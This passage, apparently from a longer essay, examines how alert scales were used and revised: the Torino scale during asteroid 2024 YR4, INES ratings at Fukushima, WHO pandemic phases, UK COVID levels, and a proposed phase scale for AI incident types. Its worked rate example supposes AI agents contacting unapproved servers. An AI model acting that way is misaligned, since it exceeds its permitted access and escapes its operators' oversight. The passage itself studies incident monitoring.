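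A Torino Scale level doesn't depend on how much time is left before the encounter, so *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) recommends always reporting the level with the encounter date. The paper also acknowledges that there is no perfect way to reduce such a many-sided problem to one number.

The Torino scale got new wording in 2005. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, told Universe Today that critics thought the original was scaring people. The calculations stayed the same, but levels 2 to 4 now merited "attention by astronomers" instead of "concern". The description of level 3 includes a forecast that new observations will most likely return the object to level 0, which prepares readers for a grade raised at a low probability of impact to fall later. Binzel told Rayl (2005) that a 2% chance of impact means odds of about 50 to 1 that the threat will go away once astronomers have enough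 data.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reviews what followed. Three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Italian service NEODyS, each calculated a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Their results were within 20% of each other but fell on either side of the boundary between levels 0 and 1, so NASA's centre assigned level 0 and the other two assigned level 1. NASA's centre moved to level 1 on 29 December.

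The centres could have split in a similar way at 1%. In late January, NASA's centre put the chance of impact at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA at 0.99%. They compared their data and methods and, according to Farnocchia's slides *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025), agreed that small differences were acceptable but that all three should cross 1% at the same time. They did so on 27 January, which spared the public conflicting grades but meant that the date of the change depended partly on coordination. Much more was at stake here than at the first boundary, because crossing 1% triggered notices to governments and the United Nations.

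NASA's figures then changed as follows:

| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth | Torino level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 January | 0.55% | 1 |
| 28 January | 1.2% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

The 3.1% was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). It relied on single measurements from two telescopes. On the same day, ESA's figure was 2.8% and NEODyS's was 2.3%, so a headline that gave only the 3.1% left out a fair amount of uncertainty.

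### Why the probability rose before it vanished

Astronomers knew the path of asteroid 2024 YR4 well, but not exactly where along that path it would be in 2032. Kennedy (2025) explains in *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* that in mid-February, an error of about 0.3 metres per second in the asteroid's speed spread its possible positions over more than 340,000 km, compared with the Earth's diameter of 12,756 km.

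For simplicity, suppose the asteroid was equally likely to be anywhere on a 340,000 km line that crosses the Earth. The Earth covers 3.75% of the line, so that is the chance of an impact. (The actual figure that day was 2.1%, because the possible positions were not spread evenly.) Now suppose new observations rule out half of the line. If the Earth is in the remaining half, it covers 7.5% of that half, so the chance of an impact doubles. Otherwise, the chance falls to zero. Both outcomes are about equally likely, so the average is still 3.75%.

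As long as the Earth stays inside the shrinking region, the probability keeps rising. For most asteroids it eventually drops to zero, but for one on a collision course it would continue to 100%, as ESA points out in *How asteroids go from threat to no sweat* (2022). On 19 February, when the published figure was 3.1%, the statistician Lumley (2025) used the martingale argument in *Low-flying rocks* to predict that the probability would most likely keep rising for a while and then suddenly plunge to zero. The plunge came within days. Lumley added the new figures below the original post without changing its text, which is a good way to keep a record.

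Farnocchia had also simulated future observations. In slides from 4 February, the probability rose above 20% in the worst simulated path, but was likely to end up below 0.1%. Borzych says such simulations helped NASA's planetary defence office give the agency's leaders better advice. They could also have helped the public, since journalists often asked why the probability kept changing.

The no-drift argument applies only if the probabilities are calibrated, and Chance doubts that they are in *How to Defuse Earth Impact Threat Announcements*. The paper proposes estimating the probability of impact by dividing the number of asteroids that hit the Earth by the number that monitoring systems list as possible threats. For an asteroid the size of Apophis, the result is less than one in a million, whereas an early published estimate gave Apophis about a 1 in 38 chance of hitting the Earth in 2029.

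But that average includes every listed asteroid of similar size, and hardly any of them ever reached 1 in 38. A better test would take only the asteroids that reached a given probability and count how many hit. Farnocchia's slides contain the numbers for a rough version of this test. An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 hits the Earth about once every 5,000 years. If one in a hundred asteroids that reach 1% hits, about one should reach 1% every 50 years, provided surveys find them all. Borzych counts two objects at level 3 or above in the past 25 years, and one of them was Apophis, which is much larger. Two cases are too few to show whether the published probabilities are too high.

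### Lowering the grade, and waiting to act

The Torino scale uses the same thresholds to raise and lower a rating. Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* reports that the asteroid 2024 YR4 dropped to level 1 as soon as its impact probability fell below 1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent its first notice on 29 January, after the probability passed 1%, but didn't send its final one until 24 February, when the probability was 0.004%. By then, simulations by NASA's centre had shown that another rise was unlikely. In practice, the notices worked as if the threshold for ending them were much lower than the threshold for starting them. The probability crossed 1% only once in each direction, so this case gives no evidence that the Torino scale needs a separate threshold for lowering.

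The asteroid also met the recommended criteria for planning a space mission against it: a chance of impact above 1%, a size above 50 metres and a possible impact within 50 years. On 5 February, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies, decided that it was too early to recommend missions and that it would review the case around the end of April, when the asteroid would be about to fade from view. Borzych reports that members expected to lose little time by waiting.

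This was a reasonable choice, because telescopes were about to provide a lot of evidence with little effort. But the delay might have mattered if the probability had kept rising. A later analysis found that a reconnaissance mission could in theory launch in December 2025, but the engineer who led the analysis said that current technology doesn't allow such a quick response.

Some evidence was available only while the grade was low. The Goldstone radar in California could have measured the asteroid until 29 December, the day NASA's centre raised it to level 1. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could have measured it until 2 January, but its observers had not heard about the new level. NASA and its partners have since tried an automatic alert on another asteroid that reached level 1 in April 2025 and returned to 0 a few days later. Telling a few observatories takes almost no effort, so under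 the cost-loss rule it is worth doing even at a very low probability. The same is true of copying an AI agent's logs before the system overwrites them.

### The same asteroid and the Moon

The chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon rose as its chance of hitting the Earth fell. NASA put the chance of a Moon impact at 0.8% on 19 February 2025, 1% a day later and 1.7% by 24 February. It reached 3.8% in the spring and 4.3% in June, after the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid's position again.

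The Torino level stayed at 0 because the scale covers only collisions with the Earth. According to Borzych, neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had been directed to monitor lunar impacts. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) examined the danger that debris from the Moon could have posed to satellites. Level 0 was correct, but a satellite operator who took it to mean "no danger" would have been falsely reassured.

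Most people expected no further observations of the asteroid until 2028, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, but astronomers found two short windows in February 2026 when Webb might see it. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which can be used to reproduce the published odds. Before the new observations, the best estimate of where the asteroid would cross a plane near the Earth had a standard error of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon, it had to cross within a band about 2,600 km wide, centred about 10,000 km from that estimate. A bell curve with that spread has about 4% of its area in the band.

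The new observations reduced the standard error to 720 km and moved the best estimate about 11,600 km farther from the band. De Wit and colleagues now expect the asteroid to pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. If the new estimate had landed in the middle of the band, the same precision would have raised the chance of impact from 4% to about 93%.

On 5 March 2026, IAWN updated its *2024 YR4* page to say that the chance of a lunar impact had dropped to zero. The network still lists its notices of 29 January and 24 February 2025 there, so anyone can see what it told governments and when.

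### Fukushima in 2011

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, the cores of three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan melted. The country's regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), issued provisional ratings on the INES scale, whose accident levels depend on damage inside the plant and the amount of radioactive material released:

| Date | Provisional rating | What NISA knew |
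| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 March | Level 4 for Unit 1 | An explosion had wrecked the reactor building, and radioactive caesium found nearby pointed to damaged fuel |
| 18 March | Level 5 for Units 1, 2 and 3 separately | All three reactors had lost cooling and had damaged cores |
| 12 April | Level 7 for the three units together | NISA estimated the release at 370,000 terabecquerels, and Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission estimated 630,000 |

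Both estimates are in the iodine-131 equivalent that INES uses. (A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.) Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels, so either estimate gives the same grade. Combining the three reactors probably didn't cause the rise in the rating, because even a third of the lower estimate, 123,000 terabecquerels, is above that threshold. In June, NISA raised its estimate to 770,000, and the rating remained at 7, the top of the scale.

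Most of the release had taken place in March. The grade rose in April because officials had better estimates, but someone who saw only the new number could easily have thought conditions at the plant had suddenly got worse.

The early ratings are defensible as descriptions of what NISA had confirmed. A grade for the harm so far can only rise while the harm continues, so its rise doesn't break the no-drift rule, which applies to forecasts of how bad the accident will turn out to be. As a forecast, Level 4 soon became hard to defend. By 14 March all three reactors had lost cooling and a second reactor building had exploded. France's nuclear safety authority publicly put the accident at Level 6 on 15 March, but NISA didn't change its rating until 18 March.

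The longer delay, from 18 March to 12 April, drew the most criticism. On 23 March, the Nuclear Safety Commission published a map of radiation doses based on estimates of the release that it had worked out backwards from environmental measurements. The rating stayed at Level 5 for almost three more weeks. Seiji Shiroya, a commissioner, told reporters in April that the early computer estimates had large margins of error and that an immediate Level 7 rating could have caused panic.

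Large margins of error are a good reason to publish a range. Officials could have written "confirmed so far: Level 5; final rating may be 6 or 7" and given a date for the next estimate. Fear of panic is harder to accept as a reason for keeping the rating at 5, because it has nothing to do with how much radioactive material had escaped. If officials already expected to raise the rating, they were publishing a figure they no longer believed.

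One accident can't prove that a regulator's forecasts are biased, since even a calibrated forecaster will sometimes revise upwards several times in a row. Shiroya's explanation is stronger evidence of bias than the sequence of ratings, because it suggests that concern about the public's reaction played a part.

The government ordered an evacuation within 3 km of the plant on the evening of 11 March and extended it to 10 km and then 20 km on 12 March, when the published level was no higher than 4. The low rating probably didn't delay evacuation orders near the plant, but people farther away had less information and may have relied on the rating more.

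## What staged alert levels did in public health

When a new influenza virus appears, the World Health Organization (WHO) has to tell more than 190 countries how close they are to a pandemic. It used a *staged ladder*, a sequence of alert levels that each come with a set of actions, so that health ministries could plan before knowing which virus would arrive. In June 2009, WHO raised its alert to the top level for a virus from which most patients recovered without treatment. Much of the dispute that followed was about what the top level meant.

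### The pandemic phases

WHO published its first pandemic plan in 1999, two years after the bird flu virus H5N1 first infected people in Hong Kong, and revised it in 2005 and 2009. All three versions used numbered phases, but the numbers changed meaning. *WHO Pandemic Phases* (2008), from Ireland's Health Protection Surveillance Centre, shows the first two lists together. In 1999, phase 1 was the start of a pandemic and phase 5 was its end. From 2005, phases 1 and 2 covered viruses in animals, and phases 3 to 5 covered a growing threat to people. Phase 5 now meant that a pandemic was probably about to begin, and phase 6 was the pandemic itself.

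The test for a pandemic changed too, as WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) shows. This was the report of an outside review committee under the American physician Harvey Fineberg. In the 1999 plan, WHO would declare a pandemic once a new virus had spread between countries in a pattern that made serious illness and death likely in at least one part of the population. The 2005 plan required "increased and sustained transmission in the general population". Severity was only one of several factors that officials might consider when choosing between phases 3, 4 and 5. In the 2009 version, the upper phases depended on where the virus was spreading:

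| Phase | What had to happen | Main action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No reports of an animal influenza virus infecting people | Planning |
| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | Planning |
| 3 | Scattered cases or small clusters, without enough spread between people to sustain outbreaks in a community | Planning |
| 4 | Confirmed spread between people that can sustain such outbreaks | Rapid containment |
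| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their pandemic plans, and others get ready |
| 6 | The same, plus at least one country in another WHO region | As in phase 5 |

WHO's pandemic scale had six phases, plus further periods for the time after the peak. The six phases led to only three sets of actions, and WHO's review committee later called the structure needlessly complex. WHO had kept six phases because countries had already built their national plans around them.

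The step from phase 5 to phase 6 also depended on how WHO groups countries into regions. Mexico, the United States and Canada are all in its region for the Americas, so sustained outbreaks in all three would have meant phase 5. An additional sustained outbreak in Britain would have meant phase 6, because Britain is in WHO's European region.

### H1N1 in 2009

In April 2009, laboratories found a new influenza virus, H1N1, in patients in Mexico and the United States. WHO put its new phase table online on 25 April, the same day that its Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met to discuss the virus. The phases then changed as follows:

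| Date | Phase | Situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 April 2009 | 3 (unchanged) | Outbreaks in Mexico and the United States |
| 27 April | 4 | Confirmed cases also in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom |
| 29 April | 5 | 148 confirmed cases in nine countries |
| 11 June | 6 | 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries (count of 9 June) |
| 10 August 2010 | Post-pandemic | Influenza returning to its seasonal pattern |

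The actions in the table soon stopped matching events. Phase 4 called for rapid containment, which meant surrounding the first outbreak with quarantine and antiviral drugs. In models, this could work only within about three weeks of the first cases. On the evening of the phase 4 declaration, WHO official Keiji Fukuda told reporters that the virus had already spread too widely to contain. WHO then sent its containment stockpile of antivirals to 72 countries to treat patients.

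WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, moved to phase 5 two days later after consulting only three members of the Emergency Committee, and the review criticised her for leaving out the others. The move to phase 6 took another six weeks. By 18 May, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom each had more than 100 confirmed cases, but phase 6 required sustained spread in the community, and many early cases were travellers or their contacts. Although the rule was based on geography, officials still had to judge when local chains of infection amounted to sustained spread.

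On 9 June, Fukuda tried to prepare the press for phase 6. He said that it would mean the virus had become established in at least two regions, and that it "does not mean that the severity of the situation has increased". He admitted that people would expect a higher number to mean more reason for concern. After declaring phase 6, WHO stopped its routine press conferences on the pandemic, a decision the WHO review called ill-advised. Journalists therefore had fewer chances to ask about the difference between spread and severity.

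### What "moderate" meant

When Chan declared phase 6, she described the pandemic as "moderate". WHO's reasons were that most people recovered without medical care, national levels of severe illness looked similar to those in an ordinary influenza season, and most health systems were coping.

But WHO hadn't defined "moderate". It promised a three-step severity scale in its guidance without saying where one step ended and the next began. Anchors that only restate a level's name have the same problem. WHO also used "mild" and "moderate" to describe both a single patient's illness and the whole pandemic. A pandemic in which nearly every case is mild can still fill hospitals if enough people catch the virus at once.

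In 2008, experts advising WHO considered rating severity with numbers. The United States already had an index with five grades, based on the share of patients who die, from under 0.1% to over 2%. WHO decided a fixed index wouldn't work for countries with such different health systems. Some experts also worried that a scale from 1 to 10 would look more precise than it was.

The early data from 2009 show why they were worried. A study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico found that 58 became critically ill and 41% of those, about 24 people, died. To estimate the risk to an infected person, officials also needed the number of people infected, which was hard to count because people with a slight cough rarely get tested. If those hospital patients came from 10,000 infections, the 24 deaths would be 0.24% of the infected, but if they came from 500,000, the deaths would be about 0.005%. On the American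 index, 0.24% is above the lowest grade and 0.005% is far below that grade's upper limit.

Hospital admissions were an unreliable substitute. Early on, Mexico and some other countries admitted every known case to slow the spread, while countries with few beds admitted far fewer. The same virus could therefore look more or less dangerous depending on hospital policy.

Forecasts made in the summer of 2009 were much too high. That August, a US presidential advisory council described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle and top of this range were about five times the corresponding later estimates. Even so, 87% of those who died were under 65, and the risk of death was seven times higher for children and twelve times higher for working-age adults than in a typical flu season. "Moderate" was a reasonable description of the total number of deaths, but it was a poor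 guide for parents and schools because it didn't reflect the higher risk to children.

### The charges against WHO

In June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is not part of the European Union, debated a report in which the British politician Paul Flynn accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money, causing unjustified fear and failing to be open about who had advised them. The same month, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in an investigation for the BMJ, a British medical journal, that some experts who had helped write WHO's influenza guidance had also done paid work for companies selling influenza drugs. WHO had not made these interests public.

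Critics also claimed that WHO had changed the definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one. Their evidence was a WHO web page that described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" until 4 May 2009, when WHO removed the phrase without notice.

WHO had drafted the phase table long before anyone had heard of the new virus, although the timing looked suspicious. The table took 17 months to write, and WHO put a draft online for comment in October 2008. WHO's review committee also found that none of the three plans contained a passage labelled as the definition of a pandemic. WHO could therefore reasonably deny changing its definition, though its critics were also reasonable in saying that severity had featured in earlier descriptions and then disappeared. A one-line definition with a date and a version number would have prevented most of this argument.

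The most serious accusation was that WHO had rushed to phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers. Phase 6 described where a virus was spreading, but declaring it also made large vaccine orders binding, because some governments had signed advance contracts for pandemic vaccine that took effect at that phase.

WHO defended itself by saying that it had followed its published criteria and acted on what it knew at the time. The Fineberg committee largely agreed, finding that WHO had, if anything, delayed declaring phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision or tried to influence it. It also argued that critics should judge WHO by the information available in mid-2009, when the pandemic's severity was still very uncertain and governments had to order vaccine.

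The weight this judgment deserves depends partly on who made it. WHO's director-general had proposed the review and WHO staff supported its work, but the reviewers saw confidential documents, held open hearings, and interviewed both Flynn and the editor of the BMJ. Possible conflicts of interest had caused the most suspicion. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared them. WHO judged that none was serious enough to exclude anyone, and kept the members' names and interests secret until the pandemic was over. The reviewers cleared WHO of wrongdoing but criticized this secrecy for feeding the suspicion.

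The argument about what WHO knew at the time is strongest for April 2009, when the reports from Mexico were alarming, but it is less useful for judging the design of the phase scale. By 11 June, WHO thought the pandemic was moderate, yet its rules required it to announce the same phase as it would have for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Governments could not tell from the phase number which of their plans to use. Many had prepared only for a severe pandemic and found it hard to scale down their response.

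### Four phases and a separate severity assessment

The Fineberg committee suggested reducing the number of phases to perhaps three: baseline, alert and pandemic. It wanted to keep defining a pandemic by spread alone. It proposed separate measures of severity, with numerical definitions of "mild", "moderate" and "severe" and a statement of how uncertain each estimate was. WHO would practise using these measures on every influenza epidemic.

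WHO replaced the ladder in May 2013 with interim guidance, WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management* (2013). The new version has four phases:

- *interpandemic*, the time between pandemics
- *alert*, when a new type of influenza virus has infected people
- *pandemic*, when it is spreading among people around the world
- *transition*, when the global risk is falling and countries can scale down

The phases no longer depend on the old rule about two countries in one region and a third in another. Under WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017), a later edition, they describe only the global situation, and each country should decide what to do from its own risk assessment. In a Q&A, WHO (2013) calls the global phase an "average" of the situation in all countries, so during an alert phase one country may be fighting a large outbreak while another is still writing plans.

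WHO also separated the phase from its formal declarations of an international emergency and of a pandemic. A scientist can therefore recommend a change of phase without triggering a billion-dollar vaccine order. But contracts and regulations can still be written to take effect on either declaration, so the director-general may face the same pressure as before when deciding whether to declare a pandemic.

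The new phases are harder for outsiders to check. In 2009, a journalist with a list of outbreaks could work out whether the conditions for phase 6 had probably been met. Now the move from alert to pandemic depends on a risk assessment, and the guidance gives no numerical threshold for it. The phases also separate spread from severity less fully than the committee wanted, since WHO confirms that they take severity into account. If WHO delayed the pandemic phase for a fast-spreading but mild virus, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was waiting for more spread or for worse disease.

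Countries now assess severity with a separate tool, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA), launched in March 2017. WHO's *Global Influenza Programme* lists four indicators:

- transmissibility, or how easily the virus spreads
- seriousness of disease, or how ill infected people become
- morbidity and mortality, or how much illness and death there is in the population
- impact on healthcare capacity

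A country chooses data for each indicator from its existing surveillance. It sets thresholds using previous years, then places current activity in a category such as low or high. Suppose a country measures seriousness by the share of hospitalized influenza patients who need intensive care. If that share was between 8% and 12% in most past seasons, 10% would be ordinary and 20% clearly high. The country could report high transmissibility and low seriousness for a virus that spreads quickly but rarely puts anyone in intensive care, without averaging the two into "moderate".

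The second edition of WHO's *Pandemic influenza severity assessment (PISA)* recommends using the tool continuously, which gives staff practice and provides the past data needed to set thresholds. But the grades are relative to each country's own past seasons, so "high" in a country with good hospitals may mean fewer deaths than "ordinary" elsewhere, and a country without several years of records can't set thresholds. Thresholds based on ordinary seasons may also be too low to distinguish a bad pandemic from a catastrophic one.

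The United States has also moved away from a single index. The *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)* from the CDC, the country's public health agency, assesses transmissibility and severity separately, compares them with past seasons and pandemics, and repeats the assessment as better data arrive.

### An emergency with no levels

The phases apply only to influenza. For any outbreak, including influenza, WHO can declare a *public health emergency of international concern* under the International Health Regulations, a treaty in force since 2007. An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, poses a health risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. The director-general decides whether to declare an emergency after hearing from an emergency committee, and there are no intermediate levels.

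A declaration allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations, but countries don't have to follow them. Chan declared an emergency over H1N1 on 25 April 2009, and WHO soon advised against closing borders or restricting trade. Several countries still banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, although there was no sign that people were catching the virus from pork. One country ordered the slaughter of all its pigs. WHO's review committee called the lack of enforceable penalties the most important structural weakness of the regulations.

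A yes-or-no alarm avoids the ladder's confusing numbers, but it gives an unsure committee no intermediate option. On 22 January 2020, a WHO emergency committee met to discuss a new coronavirus from Wuhan. There were fewer than 600 confirmed cases, nearly all in China. The members were about evenly divided on whether the outbreak was an emergency. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked them to continue the next day. They were still divided then, and he did not declare an emergency.

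The committee met again on 30 January. By then, China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases, and the virus had spread from person to person in several other countries. Confirmed cases had grown more than tenfold in a week, partly because of more testing. This time the committee advised Tedros to declare an emergency, and he did that day.

On 23 January 2020, the members had complained that the choice between declaring a full emergency and not declaring one was too restrictive, and suggested an intermediate level of alert. An expert panel had already recommended one in 2015, after the slow response to Ebola in West Africa. An intermediate level would have given the divided committee something to agree on. WHO could have told governments to check their stocks of tests and masks, and the members who thought it too early for a full emergency could still have supported one later.

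One argument against an intermediate alert level is that many governments were slow to act even after WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. An independent panel led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, but also that too many countries then waited through February to see what would happen. If they did little after WHO's highest alert, they might have done even less after a lower one. A committee could also settle for the intermediate level when the evidence already justified declaring an emergency. Another review committee, which examined how the regulations had worked during COVID-19, did not recommend an intermediate level and instead proposed that WHO send out notices about events short of an emergency, stating what countries needed to do.

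That proposal fits the cost-loss rule from the previous section. An extra level is useful if it comes with an action that costs little enough to be worth taking at a lower probability, such as checking stocks or testing travellers with pneumonia. If it changes only the label, members will argue about two thresholds instead of one.

Many governments brought in strict measures only around 11 March, when Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal effect under the regulations, unlike the January declaration. People responded to the term they knew, so the formal level may not be the one that gets attention.

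### The "pandemic emergency" tier

When WHO's member states amended the regulations in June 2024, they added a level above the existing one. An intermediate "early action alert" had appeared in a draft, but negotiators dropped it. The new top level, a *pandemic emergency*, is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
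- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and stronger international action, involving the whole of government and society.

All four conditions have to hold, so wide spread alone is not enough. On the evidence of June 2009, H1N1 would have met the first condition but probably not the second, since most health systems were coping. In late April, however, with young adults dying in Mexico, officials could have argued that there was a high risk of meeting all four. The "high risk" wording lets WHO act before hospitals are full, but it does not settle the old disagreement about how likely the worst outcome has to be.

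The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, adding the tier to the regulations for the countries that accepted them. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. WHO's recommendations remain advice even for countries that accepted them, and declaring a pandemic emergency doesn't give WHO the power to order a lockdown.

The new tier does not help a committee divided like the one in January 2020, because its members would still first have to agree that an ordinary emergency exists.

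### The UK's COVID-19 alert levels

A national government can do what WHO can't and attach legal measures to a level. In May 2020, the UK government introduced five COVID-19 alert levels and published a chart of the measures that went with them:

| Level | Situation | Measures in the chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The virus is not known to be present in the UK | Routine international monitoring |
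| 2 | Few cases and little transmission | No or minimal social distancing |
| 3 | The epidemic is in general circulation | Gradual relaxation of restrictions |
| 4 | Transmission is high or rising exponentially | The restrictions then in force |
| 5 | As level 4, and health services may be overwhelmed | Stricter social distancing |

Levels 1 to 4 described spread, and level 5 added the burden on hospitals. The chart defined some measures relative to the restrictions of May 2020, so its wording was out of date as soon as those restrictions changed.

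The chief medical officers of the four UK nations set the level on the advice of a new body, the Joint Biosecurity Centre. Ministers decided on restrictions separately, and each nation made its own rules. In England, the two compared as follows:

| Date | Alert level | Restrictions in England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June 2020 | 4 | Some pupils return to school, and six people may meet outdoors |
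| 19 June 2020 | Lowered to 3 | Pubs and restaurants reopen on 4 July |
| 21 September 2020 | Raised to 4 | Pubs have to close at 10 p.m. from 24 September, and a national lockdown begins on 5 November |
| 4 January 2021 | Raised to 5 | The prime minister announces a national lockdown the same day |
| 25 February 2021 | Lowered to 4 | The lockdown continues, and schools reopen on 8 March |
| 10 May 2021 | Lowered to 3 | Pubs may serve indoors from 17 May, and most legal limits end on 19 July |
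| 12 December 2021 | Raised to 4 | Ministers had announced new measures on 8 December |
| 24 February 2022 | 4 | The last domestic legal restrictions end |

The alert level and the restrictions usually moved in the same direction, but they changed on the same day only once, on 4 January 2021. Both decisions that day were based on the same hospital figures, so the timing doesn't show that the level caused the lockdown. The government began relaxing restrictions in June 2020 while the alert level was still 4, although the chart reserved relaxation for level 3. Over two years, level 4 coincided with a cautious reopening, a national lockdown and the end of all domestic restrictions.

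Some of these differences were justified. By February 2022, most adults had been vaccinated and the Omicron variant was causing less severe illness than earlier variants, so high transmission was less dangerous than in 2020. Following the chart would have meant keeping restrictions that no longer made sense. But once restrictions differed from the chart, the alert level was of little use to people who wanted to know what they were allowed to do.

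England used a second scale to set local restrictions. From 14 October 2020, the government placed each area in a medium, high or very high tier, and the law specified what people in each tier could do. In very high areas, for instance, many pubs had to close. The tiers' official name, "local COVID alert levels", made them easy to confuse with the national levels, which described how the medical officers saw the epidemic.

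An alert level can legitimately either require action or only describe the situation, but the scale's designers have to choose between these uses before the first emergency and publish the choice with the scale. If a level is binding, the designers should specify who must do what and check which outside contracts refer to it. If a level is only descriptive, it should not come with a chart of measures that ministers are free to ignore. WHO's phase 6 started as a description of where a virus was spreading, but vaccine contracts made it binding on governments that had no say in when WHO declared it.

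## Phases for a type of AI incident

In the invented case, five more companies found the same behaviour in their logs, but the grade for the first company's event couldn't reflect that spread. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes a scale that grades a whole type of problem, such as deepfakes or driverless car crashes, much as WHO's pandemic phases do for disease. Most of the paper's evidence comes from the AI Incident Database.

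The researchers assign a phase from two numbers. The *risk score* is how many standard deviations a month's figure is above or below the monthly average. The *trend* is the slope over three months.

| Phase | Risk score | Trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents | – |
| Rare occurrence | Low | Rising |
| Rapid expansion | Any | Rising |
| Endemic unmitigated | High | Flat or falling |
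| Endemic mitigated | Middling | Flat or falling |
| Rare mitigated | Low | Flat or falling |

Epidemiologists call a disease "endemic" when it persists at a steady level. A low but rising score fits two rows, so a rater also has to decide which rule takes precedence.

The table lists the phases in the order a problem would go through them if it appeared, spread and eventually came under control. But the rules use only current numbers, so a type of incident can skip phases or go back. Driverless cars moved into rapid expansion after fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018, and returned to their baseline within 6 to 12 months. For live monitoring, the researchers suggest accepting a lower phase only after a decline has lasted some months. This would prevent some of the switching back and forth between phases, just as a lower threshold for standing down does for the rating of a single incident.

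Policymakers would only need to monitor types in the first two phases passively. Types in the rapid expansion or endemic unmitigated phase need immediate investigation, and regulators could respond when a type enters either phase with tighter supervision, targeted audits or new codes of practice. The rules don't test whether a safeguard worked, although the word "mitigated" suggests that one did. The numbers can also fall because journalists lost interest.

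### From reports to a rate

Reports can become more common for several reasons:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose companies run 10 million agent tasks in one year, and a database receives 20 reports of agents contacting unapproved servers. The next year there are 30 million tasks and 40 reports. Reports have doubled while tasks have tripled, so the rate has fallen from 2 to 1.33 reports per million tasks. Someone who saw only the number of reports would conclude that agents were getting worse.

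The lower rate is real only if the share of incidents reported stayed the same. If that share fell from 40% to 20%, the true number of incidents rose from 50 to 200, and the true rate rose from 5 to 6.7 per million tasks. Even a perfect count of tasks, the denominator of the rate, can't correct for changes in reporting.

The method in the paper tries to remove these distortions before it looks for phases.

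Recent months always look quieter than they were because some reports haven't arrived yet. For vehicles, the mean reporting delay was 170 days, but the fitted curve has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. The researchers estimate what share of reports normally arrives within a given time and divide recent counts by it. This correction is called *nowcasting*. If 40% of reports usually arrive within a month and last month has 4 so far, the estimate is 10. They corrected the last six months for vehicles and the last four for deepfakes, where one report in the latest month could count as up to five. The current phase therefore depends partly on these corrected counts, which are the least certain figures.

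**Exposure.** When someone has counted the uses, the researchers divide the number of incidents by that count. Otherwise they need a *proxy*, a quantity that should rise and fall with use.

A regression estimates how many incidents to expect given exposure, date and how often people search for the topic on Google, a proxy for media attention. The risk signal is the difference between the actual and expected counts. For deepfakes, an increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

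**Regimes.** The last step is to find periods in which the series behaves differently. A *changepoint search* divides the series into segments, each with its own average, and adds a penalty to the error for every break. For example, if six monthly scores are 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, a single average of 3 misses each by 2, for a total squared error of 24. A break in the middle reduces the error to zero, so the search keeps the break if the penalty is below 24. The number of segments depends heavily on the penalty. For deepfakes, the lowest penalty tested gave eight segments and the highest gave two.

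A *hidden Markov model* instead assumes that each month belongs to an unseen state, such as quiet or busy, with its own typical count and its own chances of changing to another state. Fitting the model means finding the sequence of states that best explains the counts. This failed on the vehicle data, which were so sparse that each state came to represent a single number, such as "one incident". The researchers kept six states to match their six phases, so the model provides no independent evidence that there are six phases.

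### Driverless cars

The vehicle data contain 75 incidents over 128 months, from 2014 to 2025, and 73 of those months have no incidents. The researchers checked the data against records from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Companies testing driverless cars in California must report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year.

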